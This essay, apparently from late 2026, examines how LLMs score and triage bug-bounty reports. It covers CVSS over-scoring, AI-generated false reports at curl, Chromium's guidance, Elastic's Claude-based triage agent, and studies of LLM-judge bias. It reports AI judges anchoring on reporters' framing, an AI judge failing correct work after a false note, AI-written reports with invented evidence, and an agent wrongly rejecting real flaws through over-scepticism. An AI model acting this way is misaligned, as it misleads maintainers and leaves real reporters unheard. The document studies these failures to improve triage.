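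Feng and colleagues count this as a confusion because, in their reading of CVSS, a missing fact is unknown and the scorer should rate only what the report supports. Human scorers don't always do this. Under the worst-case policy behind the disputed curl scores, a flaw published without any details gets a 10.0, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. FIRST recommends something similar for software libraries, which other programs can use in ways the analyst cannot foresee. For a flaw in an image-conversion library, the analyst should assume that some program feeds it pictures from strangers over a network. But FIRST wants a reasonable worst case and asks the analyst to state the assumption. An LLM trained on public scores may well have picked up this habit from human scorers without learning to explain the assumption.

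Dixit and colleagues describe a case in which the severity score depended on a fact missing from the description, namely what privileges an attacker would need. The description of CVE-2024-0003 mentioned a "malicious user" and an "administrative service". NIST took "administrative service" to mean that an attacker would need high privileges, and scored the vulnerability 7.2. The fine-tuned model rated every other metric correctly but rated the vulnerability as needing no privileges, which raised the score to 9.8. The researchers thought the model's reading was reasonable, given how little the text said.

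Their results also qualify the earlier finding that longer descriptions are no easier to score. The fine-tuned model gave the right severity label to 61.7% of the shortest quarter of descriptions (those under about 194 characters) and 74.4% of those between 285 and 444 characters. Accuracy did not rise further for longer descriptions. A few more words seem to help when a description is very short, and a linear correlation across all lengths could easily miss that.

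This bias matters for triage because it favours incomplete reports. An LLM asked only about severity may rank a vague report above one whose author carefully states that the attacker needs an administrator's account. Raising every score by one point would not change the order of the queue, but reports with gaps or dramatic predictions rise more than others, so the flaws described in the reports they overtake wait longer.

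### Why a low score needs evidence of absence

One believable route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, but a low score implies that no worse route exists, and reports rarely contain enough information to rule one out. Feng and colleagues therefore expect scores to rise whenever that information is missing, even if the model is otherwise well calibrated.

The CVSS formula makes the problem worse. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, without an account, special conditions or a victim's help, scores at least 5.3 (Medium) if it does any damage. Requiring an ordinary account lowers that minimum to 4.3, still Medium. If the attacker also needs a victim to click on something, the minimum falls to 3.5, which is Low. A model that assumes there are no obstacles when a report doesn't include any will therefore never rate such a flaw Low, however minor the damage.

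Accuracy by type of flaw fits this account. Median accuracy across the prompted and fine-tuned set-ups was 28.6% for flaws that let users upload any kind of file, against 62.5% for access-control flaws. The harm an uploaded file can do depends on whether the server will run it, which the reporter may not know. But most types had 5 to 18 reports, so these differences are only rough estimates.

Someone with access to the code could often settle the question, for example by checking whether any internet-facing part of a program calls the faulty function. The reporter has little incentive to check when the answer might reduce the bounty.

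The three confusions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from four reports. Feng and colleagues did not count how often each occurred in the other 236, or test whether rewording the benchmark reports changed the scores. A simple test would be to delete every sentence about what an attacker could do next, score all 240 reports again and compare the results. Without such a test, the benchmark shows that models often score real reports too high, but not how much of the excess is due to the reporters' prose.

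### Separating the effect from the claim

Feng and colleagues tried something close to this on a small scale. They designed a form that separates what a reporter demonstrated from what the reporter predicts.

| What the form records | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| The affected component and the authority it runs under | Scope depends on authority, not on the amount of damage |
| How input reaches the flaw, and who controls it | Shows whether an attacker needs to be on the machine |
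| Conditions for the attack, such as settings, a login or a victim's action | Makes obstacles visible |
| What the attacker gains the power to do | Basis for rating the damage |
| What the proof of concept actually did | Basis for rating the damage |
| Further consequences claimed by the reporter, word for word | Kept for reference but not scored |
| Facts that the report does not establish, metric by metric | Lets the model leave a rating open |
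| A summary of the evidence without the attack code | Reveals less about how to exploit the flaw |

An LLM that had not seen the published scores converted four reports into this form: the three that the researchers had chosen at random for close study and one about changing an account's e-mail address. Two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 5.5, then scored both versions of each report. Opus also had a programming tool and a copy of the CVSS specification.

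The e-mail report described a website that let users change their e-mail address without re-entering their password. Such reports can be very short. *No password confirmation on sensitive action like email change* (nehalr777, 2022), an example from Huntr, gives five steps: log in, open the preferences page, change the address, save, and notice that no password is required.

Opus reasoned from the original report that someone who changed the address could then request a password reset, receive the link and take over the account. It rated the damage to both confidentiality and integrity high, for a score of 6.1. The reporter had not claimed any of this. Given the form, Opus still mentioned a possible takeover but rated both kinds of damage low, for a score of 4.2. By the formula, lowering those two ratings alone would have cut the score by about 2.7 points instead of 1.9, so Opus must also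 have changed at least one other rating in a way that raised the score.

The form's wording also affected the score. In an earlier version, the converting model had added that the reporter did not claim a takeover, and Opus scored that version 2.4. That remark made a difference of 1.8 points. An LLM's summary can therefore introduce its own framing, just as a reporter's narrative can.

It is also unclear which score was right. Huntr scored the flaw 8.1, and NVD scored it 3.5. Huntr's score includes the account takeover, which is defensible because most websites send reset links to whatever address is on file. NVD's lower score is defensible because an attacker must already be inside the victim's account to change the address, and FIRST tells analysts to count only what the attacker gains beyond their existing access. Restructuring the report moved Opus's score closer to NVD's and further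 from Huntr's, so whether it improved the answer depends on which score is used as the reference.

The other reports give more reason for caution. A flaw that let attackers inject code had published scores of 9.4 and 9.8. Opus gave it 9.8 from the original report but 7.8 from the form, which recorded that the code calling the faulty function was local. Haiku gave the path traversal only 4.0 when it had the form, because the proof of concept had created a file without showing that it could overwrite one. A form meant to prevent over-triage can evidently cause under-triage when a reporter finds a serious flaw but demonstrates only limited damage.

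The form also led Haiku to mark more ratings as undetermined, 26 of 32 across the four reports, up from 10 with the originals. This avoids unsupported ratings, but it leaves most of the work to a person.

Feng and colleagues point out that a dishonest reporter who is paid by severity could still use the form to exaggerate. The most obvious place to do so is the field for what the attacker gains the power to do. A reporter who had only made a program create an empty file could write there that the flaw lets an attacker run any command. Leaving a necessary login out of the list of conditions would also make the flaw seem more severe. Checking such entries against the proof of concept would help, but the researchers leave open how to automate this, and no reporter has yet filled in the form.

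They also suggest that a person should review any High or Critical rating that rests on a chain of consequences, a change of scope or missing information. This would catch many exaggerated reports but miss the path traversal that Haiku had scored 4.0.

### Evidence from newer models

The eight models in the main test were old by late 2026. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because the more capable of the eight were not reliably more accurate, but that is weak evidence about models a generation or two later. The e-mail report is better evidence that newer models can still read a takeover into a modest claim, but it is a single report, and Opus made no arithmetic errors on any of the four reports.

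A larger sample comes from a different task. Anthropic has used its Claude Mythos Preview model to search open-source software for flaws and rate their severity. By May 2026, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated High or Critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and 1,094 to be High or Critical, so about 31% of the real flaws were less severe than the model had estimated.

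Agreement was higher in an earlier sample. Tom's Hardware quoted Anthropic as saying that expert contractors had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in about 90% of 198 reports. The later sample is nearly nine times as large, but it includes only the flaws that the model rated most severe. Checking only those makes almost any imperfect scorer seem to overrate severity, because flaws that it rated too low are left out. Mythos Preview was also rating flaws that it had found itself by examining software, so neither figure shows how it would respond to someone else's account of the damage.

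Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that records separate severity ratings from Claude, an outside firm and the software's maintainer. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings. In principle, these ratings allow comparison at every severity level. But Anthropic prioritizes Critical and High findings when it reports flaws to maintainers, so a serious flaw that Claude had rated Low would be among the last to get a second rating.

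## Why good writing stopped signalling a real bug at curl and Chromium

A severity score is only meaningful if the flaw exists. The curl project, which disputed inflated CVSS scores for real bugs, also had to handle reports of bugs that did not exist. By late 2023, some of these reports were written in good English and followed the format that security teams ask for.

People triaged curl's reports. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers in September 2025, and they tested claims against the software itself. Their history shows how the reports changed once anyone could produce a well-written one, but not how an LLM would have judged the same reports.

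### A buffer overflow that did not exist

On 28 December 2023 a HackerOne user sent curl the report now public as *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024). A buffer overflow happens when a program copies more data into a block of memory than it can hold. The excess overwrites adjacent memory, which sometimes lets an attacker run code. The report cited a line where curl uses strcpy, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits. The text was a nonce, a random value that a program sends when it opens a WebSocket connection (one over which both sides can send messages at any time).

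In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg explained why he took the report seriously. He had never dealt with the user, but the account had a decent reputation on HackerOne. The report was neat and detailed, and looked better to him than the average first message from a stranger.

| Part of the report | Why it looked convincing | What it failed to show |
|---|---|---|
| Link to an exact line of curl's code | The line did use strcpy | That the copied text could ever be too long |
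| Three numbered steps to reproduce the flaw | Security teams ask for such steps | Any actual request, oversized value or crash |
| Proposed fix, with code | Suggested that the reporter understood the flaw | Anything particular to curl, since the same advice suits most uses of strcpy |
| Link to a public catalogue of weaknesses | Gave the flaw a standard classification | That curl had this weakness |
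| Claim that an attacker could run code | Overflows can have this effect | That there was an overflow |

The third step for reproducing the flaw was to "observe" that the code uses strcpy, which anyone could do without triggering anything.

Nineteen minutes after acknowledging the report, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, and he asked where it was. The replies contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He suspected that an LLM had written the replies but could not be sure. The claim was wrong because a program opening a WebSocket connection generates the nonce itself from 16 random bytes, so an attacker cannot lengthen it, and because curl checks the length before copying. Almost two years later, *Buffer Overflow in WebSocket Handshake (lib/ws.c:1287)* (aybanda, 2025) reported the same use of strcpy, even though it mentioned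 the length check.

A cruder false report from October 2023 had taken up much less of the curl team's time. The reporter claimed that details of an unpublished flaw had leaked, and volunteered that Google's Bard chatbot had helped find this out. Stenberg concluded from the two cases that a bad report does more harm the better it looks, because someone has to work longer to reject it.

### Curl's figures, 2019 to 2026

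Curl paid for confirmed flaws from April 2019 until the end of January 2026. Stenberg published figures during that period, but they did not always measure the same things.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | 415 in total | 15% | 19% were ordinary bugs or similar |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% | About 20% were AI slop |
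| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Almost every report used AI |
| November 2026, one batch from an AI scanner | 45 | 11% | 80% were ordinary bugs |

AI slop is AI-generated text that nobody has properly checked. In July 2025, Stenberg (2025) estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week, and some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. The threat of a lower HackerOne reputation did little to deter newcomers, who could open another account.

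Obvious AI slop cannot explain the whole fall in the confirmed share. Adding it to the earlier mix of reports until it made up 20% of the total would have lowered the share only from 15% to about 12%. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", equally bad reports without clear signs of AI, though he often suspected that AI had played a part in those too. A shortage of real flaws is a less likely explanation. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the security company Aisle alone found 35 over the next year or so, using AI tools and skilled staff.

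In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) described ending payments as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". By then AI was also helping people find real flaws. Stenberg's newsletter of 13 December 2025 describes a week with six reports, two of them clearly slop and one a real problem. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. A news article excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* said Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have stopped these along with the slop.

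Curl left HackerOne for GitHub at the start of February 2026 and went back in March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem from then on. The share of reports that were confirmed returned to its 2024 level or slightly above, at about twice the volume of 2025, so the number of valid reports rose sharply even though nearly all of them now used AI. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone on social media asked what curl had done.

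That is probably most of the explanation but perhaps not all of it, since curl had just stopped paying for reports. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which better tools explain more easily than curl's decision does. But rewards may still attract careless reporters. Google's programme offered money, and Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped taking reports about its open-source products in October 2026 after a surge of invalid AI-generated ones.

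The errors that remained at curl were mostly exaggerations. In October, Stenberg (2026, *ignore the slop*) wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the past few months had involved AI. He found them typically accurate but much too long, and said that AI, like human reporters, was still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects produced 45 findings, all of which Anthropic presented as vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The change suggested in one of the rejected findings would have created the weakness it warned about.

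These shares depend on what curl counts as a vulnerability. The team had recently raised its requirements for a Low-severity vulnerability, so some findings that counted as ordinary bugs in November might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

### What good writing used to reveal

Before LLMs, writing a clear and detailed security report took skill and time. Someone hoping for quick money would seldom put that much work into a guess, and someone who did not understand the code would struggle to write about it plausibly. Good writing therefore suggested that the reporter was serious and competent, which made the bug more likely to be real. Stenberg recalled that rubbish reports used to be as easy to spot as the most stupid spam.

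How useful polish is for identifying real reports depends on how much more common it is among them than among false ones. Suppose 15% of all reports are real, and only the share of polished reports in each group changes.

| Invented situation | Real reports that are polished | False reports that are polished | Chance that a polished report is real | Chance that a plain report is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
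| Polish takes effort | 60% | 20% | 35% | 8% |
| Mostly careless reporters use LLMs | 60% | 90% | 11% | 41% |
| Nearly everyone uses LLMs | 95% | 95% | 15% | 15% |

When polish takes effort, a triager who reads the polished reports first will find real flaws sooner. When the reporters using LLMs are mostly careless, that order delays finding real flaws, so it makes sense to start with the plain reports. But 60% of the real reports are polished, and those would have to wait. Once nearly everyone uses LLMs, polish no longer helps the triager tell real reports from false ones. Curl seems to have nearly reached that point by late 2026.

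Reports became much cheaper to write but not to check. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quoted an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Checking them all, at half an hour of an engineer's time each, came to $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

LLMs can imitate evidence as well as prose. The same slides analyze a report whose debugging session, crash and memory readings were all fictitious. A proof of concept is still useful, however little effort it took, because someone can run it and check the result. By October 2026, AI was often producing good proofs of concept for curl.

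A reader who can't run anything has to rely on other cues, such as the reporter's name. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argued that finding possible flaws is now easy and that the bottleneck is working out which ones are real. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, thinks outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. Curl's work with Aisle shows how useful such trust can be, but that doesn't help a newcomer who has a single real flaw to report.

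Any triager, human or LLM, who treats polish as a sign of truth faces the same loss of information. We can't tell from curl's history whether LLMs do treat it that way. Stenberg rejected the WebSocket report by reading the code and questioning the reporter. An AI system with only the text could have done neither, though it might have noticed that the steps contained nothing to run. Long reports annoy curl's maintainers because they take up scarce time, but an LLM has less trouble with length, so that reason for disliking AI-written text may not apply to it.

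### Chromium's advice on reports that look AI-written

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *Shepherding AI Reports*, its undated guidance for triagers, starts from the observation that AI-generated reports are often nonsense and that even the good ones bury the important facts in too many words.

Chromium's guidance lists signs that AI wrote a report. Many concern substance, such as functions that do not exist, irrelevant CVE numbers, or a claimed crash without a stack trace (the list of functions that were running when the program failed). Others concern style, including heavy use of emojis, long accounts of the possible damage, and explanations that a human researcher would consider too obvious to write down. Chromium warns that a single sign is not proof but should make the triager very suspicious.

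According to the guidance, using AI does not automatically make a report invalid, but triagers should be "extra aggressive" with AI reports and can generally give them lower priority than reports that look human-written and high-quality. They should skip the prose and go to the code, check any references, and look over the proof of concept before deciding whether to run it. They may close a report without detailed analysis if it has neither a simple proof of concept that looks like it could work nor a believable stack trace.

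Most of this advice is to focus on what a triager can check rather than on the writing, which removes much of the advantage a polished false report would otherwise have. The priority rule is different because it makes an author's wait depend on how the report looks.

Chromium wrote this list of signs for human triagers. But Google's *Stronger with every update* (July 2026) described how Chrome uses Gemini to automate finding, triaging and patching flaws, so people may no longer make all of these decisions. If an LLM used the same list, it could apply it very consistently to every report, including those where the signs are misleading.

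### Whether real finders lose out

A researcher might find a real flaw in Chrome, write it up in Portuguese and ask an LLM for a professional English version. If the LLM adds a page about possible damage, explains what a browser is for and puts emojis in the code, the report will show several of Chromium's signs of LLM writing, even though the researcher did the work. With a good proof of concept, it should still get a proper examination, but later than a similar report that looked human. If the proof of concept is complicated and the flaw causes no crash, there is no stack trace to offset those signs, and a triager could close the report after a quick look. A vague report by a human might be treated no better, since Chromium has separate advice on speculative reports.

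In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg expected that triagers would learn to recognise AI text and reject reports because of it. He thought this would be unfortunate for people who had used AI to translate their reports, which he saw nothing wrong with.

There appears to be no published evidence that this happens. The guidance contains no figures on how long AI-looking reports wait or how many real ones triagers close, and nobody seems to have compared reports of the same finding written in both styles. Some results suggest that any penalty is not severe. Google paid the company XBOW a record $250,000 for a Chrome exploit that XBOW's researchers had built with an OpenAI model (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). But XBOW had a complete working attack, which would have impressed a triager however the report was written.

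Liu and colleagues provide more informative evidence. They found that AI writing made no detectable difference to the odds of maintainers judging a report valid. A strong bias against AI text would probably have lowered those odds, unless AI-written reports described better findings that offset it. However, their result doesn't cover waiting times, which Chromium's priority rule affects. Curl's reports can't settle the matter either, because all the recent ones have involved AI, leaving no human-written reports for comparison.

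People who find real bugs are more clearly harmed when a project stops accepting reports altogether. OpenAI executive Michael Aiello said that most AI-submitted reports probably describe real bugs of some degree, and that some overwhelmed maintainers have stopped taking them (Otto, 2026, *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice*). Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). A complete stop like curl's also excludes carefully handwritten reports, so the harm comes from the number of reports, not the style of any one report.

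Curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice". This is harder for someone who can't write English without AI, but it need not exclude them. Stenberg says a good report opens with a short paragraph written by a person and then gives the full version. A few clumsy sentences would be enough for the opening paragraph.

A direct test would start with flaws that a project has already confirmed. Researchers would write up each flaw twice with the same facts and proof of concept, once plainly and once in the style of an LLM, and randomly assign the versions to triagers who did not know whether the flaw was real. Differences in waiting time and in how often reports were closed would measure the penalty for LLM-style writing. Curl also publishes every report after dealing with it, so anyone with enough time could search the rejected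 ones for real flaws.

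## Elastic's triage agent and the pull of the reporter's claims

Curl's maintainers catch false reports by testing them against the software. Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, uses an LLM for much of that work. Kakavas (2026), in *Agents vs. agents*, writes that Elastic's bug bounty used to get 600 to 850 reports a year but got more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026. A typical report takes an experienced engineer 30 to 60 minutes to triage, while running the LLM system on it costs about $2. The system handles only reports that get past HackerOne's AI filter.

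According to Elastic, anchoring on the report's framing is the biggest cause of wrong triage decisions by both people and AI. Anchoring means staying too close to a judgement the report has already suggested. For example, someone who reads that a flaw is critical starts by assessing it as critical.

### One report in eight stages

In an invented example, a reporter submits "CRITICAL: server-side request forgery in Watcher". Watcher is Elastic's alerting feature, and it can fetch data from web addresses. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. The reporter shows Watcher fetching a page from an internal network but doesn't say what privileges the test account had. Anthropic's Claude takes the report through eight stages.

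| Stage | What Claude does | The Watcher report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | Extracts the claim, product, version, type of flaw and supposed damage | Watcher can reach internal pages; claimed severity Critical |
| 2. Validity | Decides whether this is a security problem or intended behaviour | Watcher fetches web addresses by design, so it is a flaw only if a non-administrator can do this or if it gets around a security control |
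| 3. Realistic exploitability | Works out who would attack, what access they already have and what they would gain | Depends on the account's privileges |
| 4. Applicability | Checks that Elastic maintains the product and supports the version | Yes |
| 5. CVSS score | Rates the severity independently | 6.5 for an ordinary account, 4.9 for an administrator's (if the only damage is a serious leak and the scope is unchanged) |
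| 6. Feasibility of a test | Decides whether a test environment could settle the claim | Yes |
| 7. Recommendation | Chooses to reproduce the flaw, accept it as theoretical, reject it or ask for more information | Ask about the account |
| 8. Self-challenge | Looks for framing, anchoring and inconsistency with past decisions | Check that the word "critical" had no influence |

Elastic calls the third stage the most important. It is meant to prevent the mistake of treating possible damage as established, which Feng and colleagues saw in other LLMs.

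The second stage relies on rules that a general-purpose model would not know. For example, Elastic counts a single crafted request that crashes a server as a bug, but not a flood of thousands of requests. About 40% of its denial-of-service reports describe such floods. Good prose shouldn't get a report past this kind of rule, but a reporter who doesn't know the rule can easily leave out the fact it depends on, as in the Watcher example. Claude can then ask for the fact, guess it or reject the report. Elastic has not published how often Claude does each.

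### The second review, the test and the engineer

A separate run of Claude then reviews the report. It analyzes the report and assigns its own CVSS score before it receives the first analysis, so the first score cannot anchor the second. It then compares the two analyses and checks whether the first run applied Elastic's rules, and whether it repeated the reporter's language or arrived at the severity the reporter had claimed. It can agree, correct individual ratings or disagree. If it disagrees, the process stops and an engineer gets both analyses.

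The second review is independent of the first analysis, but both use Claude and read the reporter's text, so the word "CRITICAL" could push both in the same direction. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that even six different LLMs often misjudged the same vulnerability descriptions. *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, by Nitu at the software company Splunk, describes two AI reviewers that validate code separately, on different models where available, and compare findings only after both finish. Different models may have different tendencies, but they still read the same claims. A stricter design would withhold the reporter's severity rating from the second reviewer until it had given its own.

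Treating a match with the claimed severity as a warning sign also puts accurate reports under the same suspicion as exaggerated ones, because accurate reports produce matches too.

If the analysis recommends a test, a temporary virtual machine sets up a copy of Elastic's software and runs the reporter's steps in a container with no internet access by default. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. The others often fail because the reporter used an old, unpatched version or because the behaviour is normal for that configuration. Incomplete steps could also make a test fail when the flaw is real. The analysis rejects roughly 70% of reports before they reach testing.

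An engineer makes the final decision on every report after reading a comment with the agent's analysis, objections and test results. Elastic concludes that the agent's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety", which seems too optimistic. The comment is meant to let the engineer decide in minutes, and an engineer who first reads a well-argued rejection may anchor on it, just as the agent may anchor on the reporter's claims.

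An AI judge can make this mistake even when it can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still marked the task as failed, because an "expert" had falsely claimed otherwise in a note. It passed the same work when there was no note. Engineers may resist such notes better, but Elastic has not published how often they overrule the agent.

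### What Elastic's figures measure

Early versions of the agent adopted the report's language without checking it in over 30% of analyses. An analysis can repeat a reporter's words and still reach the right answer, so this figure is not the share of wrong decisions. Elastic then added the framing checks but has not published a comparable figure for the current version.

In validation tests, the second review caught problems in roughly 15% of cases. Some CVSS scores were too high because the first run underestimated the privileges an attacker would need. In other cases, the first run missed a product rule or anchored on the claimed severity. Elastic reports only the combined figure, so the share due to anchoring is unknown. All the examples involve over-triage, and most of the checks are for excessive generosity. Elastic describes no equivalent check for reports that understate a serious flaw.

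Elastic calibrated the agent by comparing its recommendations with engineers' decisions on past reports, starting with a sample of 300. In each of five rounds, the team examined the errors, added rules and ran the agent again. Accuracy rose from 75% to 84%. Precision, the share of reports the agent would accept that engineers had in fact accepted, rose from 52% to 68%.

These two figures don't determine how many valid reports the agent missed. With 84% accuracy and 68% precision, it would have missed 24 if 75 of the 300 reports were valid, but only 11 if 90 were. The 84% is probably too high, since the team tuned its rules on these same reports.

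The full set of 3,317 reports revealed new failures. The agent accepted too many reports of injection flaws, in which an attacker inserts commands into a program's input. It also rejected real cross-site scripting flaws because it was, in Elastic's words, "too skeptical". Access control was the hardest category. Adding more rules made the model give less weight to the existing ones. Elastic reorganised the rules, added examples from past reports and adjusted the thresholds for particular categories.

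Elastic says its triage agent agreed with engineers on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes, but doesn't say whether any of these reports were also used in the calibration. It plans to publish figures from live use, which would be a better test.

Elastic's 85% figure measures agreement with a human, and Elastic does not break it down by writing quality. As with published CVSS scores, a verdict can match past decisions and still be wrong, especially if engineers also anchor on framing, as Elastic believes they do. When people ask Nitu for a figure such as 99% confidence, he asks whether they mean agreement with a human, correct verdicts on a measured test set, or the model's rating of its own answer.

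### How acceptance rates help and harm

According to Elastic, the most effective change was telling the agent how often engineers had accepted each category of report. The rate was below 10% for some categories and above 50% for others. The agent requires stronger evidence for reports in rarely accepted categories, but doesn't reject them automatically.

Bayes' rule shows why this helps. It multiplies the odds that a report is valid by how many times more common the evidence is in valid reports than in invalid ones. A 5% acceptance rate means odds of 1 to 19. If a clear, consistent account is ten times as common in valid reports as in invalid ones, the odds become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or 34%. The numbers in the table are all invented.

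| Evidence | How many times more common in valid reports | Chance of being valid if engineers accept 50% of the category | Chance of being valid if they accept 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough account with one telling detail | 2 | 67% | 10% |
| Clear account with consistent steps | 10 | 91% | 34% |
| Successful reproduction | 100 | 99% | 84% |

An agent that assumed a 50% acceptance rate everywhere would be 91% sure that a clear report in the rare category was valid, when about two-thirds of such reports are invalid. Knowing the real rate prevents that over-triage. But if the agent rejects everything below 50%, it will reject both rough and clear reports in the rare category. It would not reject the same rough report in the other category, so the rule is hardest on people who report an unusual flaw and describe it badly.

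A 10% chance of being valid is not a good reason to close a report when a test is cheap. Elastic's reproductions cost at most about $4.90 each, so testing every rough report in the rare category would cost about $51 per valid flaw, plus the engineers' time, if the test worked for every valid report. A successful test would raise the probability that a report is valid to 84%, but only reports that pass the analysis are tested.

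Categories can also be too broad. Elastic's code is public, so it rejects information disclosure reports that show only exposed source code or version numbers. A leaked password is also information disclosure, but those rejections are little evidence of whether the leak is real.

The agent may also count the acceptance rate twice, because the first run uses it and the second run checks the recommendation against it. If both runs counted it as separate evidence against the report, the 34% in the example would fall below 3%. Elastic has not reported whether this happens. It also plans to feed engineers' decisions back into the calibration data. If the agent's scepticism made engineers reject more reports in a category, the recorded acceptance rate would fall, making the agent more sceptical.

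Nitu, Splunk's system, takes the opposite approach to rejections. It needs positive proof before it calls a report a duplicate, a false positive or a customer's configuration mistake. Without that proof, the case stays incomplete. This protects poorly written reports of real flaws, but it leaves more unresolved reports for people to handle.

### Length, authority and confidence in controlled experiments

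Elastic observed its triage agent handling real reports while its engineers kept changing the agent. Elastic did not reword reports to see whether the agent's decisions changed, so its figures cannot isolate the effect of writing style. Several experiments with LLM judges have measured that effect separately, but they used summaries, chatbot answers, research papers or code instead of bug-bounty reports.

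Results on length bias vary with the model and the test. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, but longer summaries may have contained more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padding and content separately. On a scale where positive scores mean a preference for padded answers and zero means no preference, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. All five models tested preferred the longer answer when it was more complete. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against generalising from that result.

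Newer models may even penalize padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave LLM judges pairs of answers, one known to be better. Padding the worse answer changed 16% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, beyond the changes from asking again. For five models from 2026, it changed at most 3%. But padding the better answer changed 10% to 19% of the newer models' verdicts, because they marked it down. A reporter who has an LLM expand a short, accurate report might therefore make it less convincing.

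Appeals to authority don't always help either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's. But when Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the better answer, the 2026 models changed 26 to 35% of their verdicts. The models had already preferred that answer about three-quarters of the time, so many of these changes were probably away from it. That may have been sensible, since some of the citations were implausible.

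The evidence on confidence is more consistent. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM rewrite 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing the tone but not the content. Six LLM reviewers gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as they gave it to the hedged version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the hedged one.

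Hedging seems to have lowered scores more than emphatic wording raised them. Adding hedges to confident papers lowered the scores from all three models tested this way, while removing emphatic words clearly affected only one. The hedged papers were unusually cautious, though, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals. In a bug report, a hedge such as "may allow" can also convey information about the evidence, because it may mean that the reporter has not confirmed the damage.

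The same study found little difference between writing typical of native and non-native English speakers. But both versions were grammatical and of publishable quality, so the result does not cover typos or broken sentences.

### Claims about code

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to security triage, asking eight LLMs whether pieces of code were vulnerable and changing only the accompanying text. One test used 435 vulnerable C and C++ samples and their 435 harmless counterparts. When told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable rather than safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable samples and 32 points more of the harmless ones. GPT-5.2 flagged 9 points fewer of the vulnerable samples and 11 points fewer of the harmless ones. The label changed how often the models flagged code but had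 little effect on how well they distinguished vulnerable code from harmless code.

All eight models also found fewer of the vulnerable samples when the prompt stressed the delays caused by false alarms than when it stressed the danger of a breach. The gap ranged from 14 to 36 points. Elastic's instructions encourage scepticism, which may explain its rejected cross-site scripting reports, but Elastic did not test this.

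A false claim of danger may do less harm when the model can read the code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave LLMs true and false notes about C and C++ functions. False notes that a safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because models often searched for the check and found it. By analogy, an exaggerated bug report might prompt a useful search, while a modest one with the false claim "only an administrator can do this" might go unchallenged. Nobody has tested this with bug-bounty reports.

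Liu and Gao also tried ways to stop models from trusting false reassurance. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes, much as Elastic's second run forms its own view before seeing the first analysis, raised accuracy by only 5 points. Checking each claim in a separate call, then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, raised it by 12 points in a test on 300 new pairs of functions. A second model's gain was about half as large and not statistically significant. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, likewise reduced anchoring by making LLM judges of summaries record their evidence before scoring. For the Watcher report, this would mean establishing which accounts can make the request before any person or AI considers whether the flaw is critical.

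## Automatic closing of reports at HackerOne and HackenProof

An engineer still makes every final decision at Elastic, but HackerOne's agents have been closing reports by themselves since the summer of 2026. In automatic closure, software rejects a report before any person has read it. Nobody will notice a wrongly closed report unless the reporter objects or someone at the company looks again.

### HackerOne's four kinds of closure

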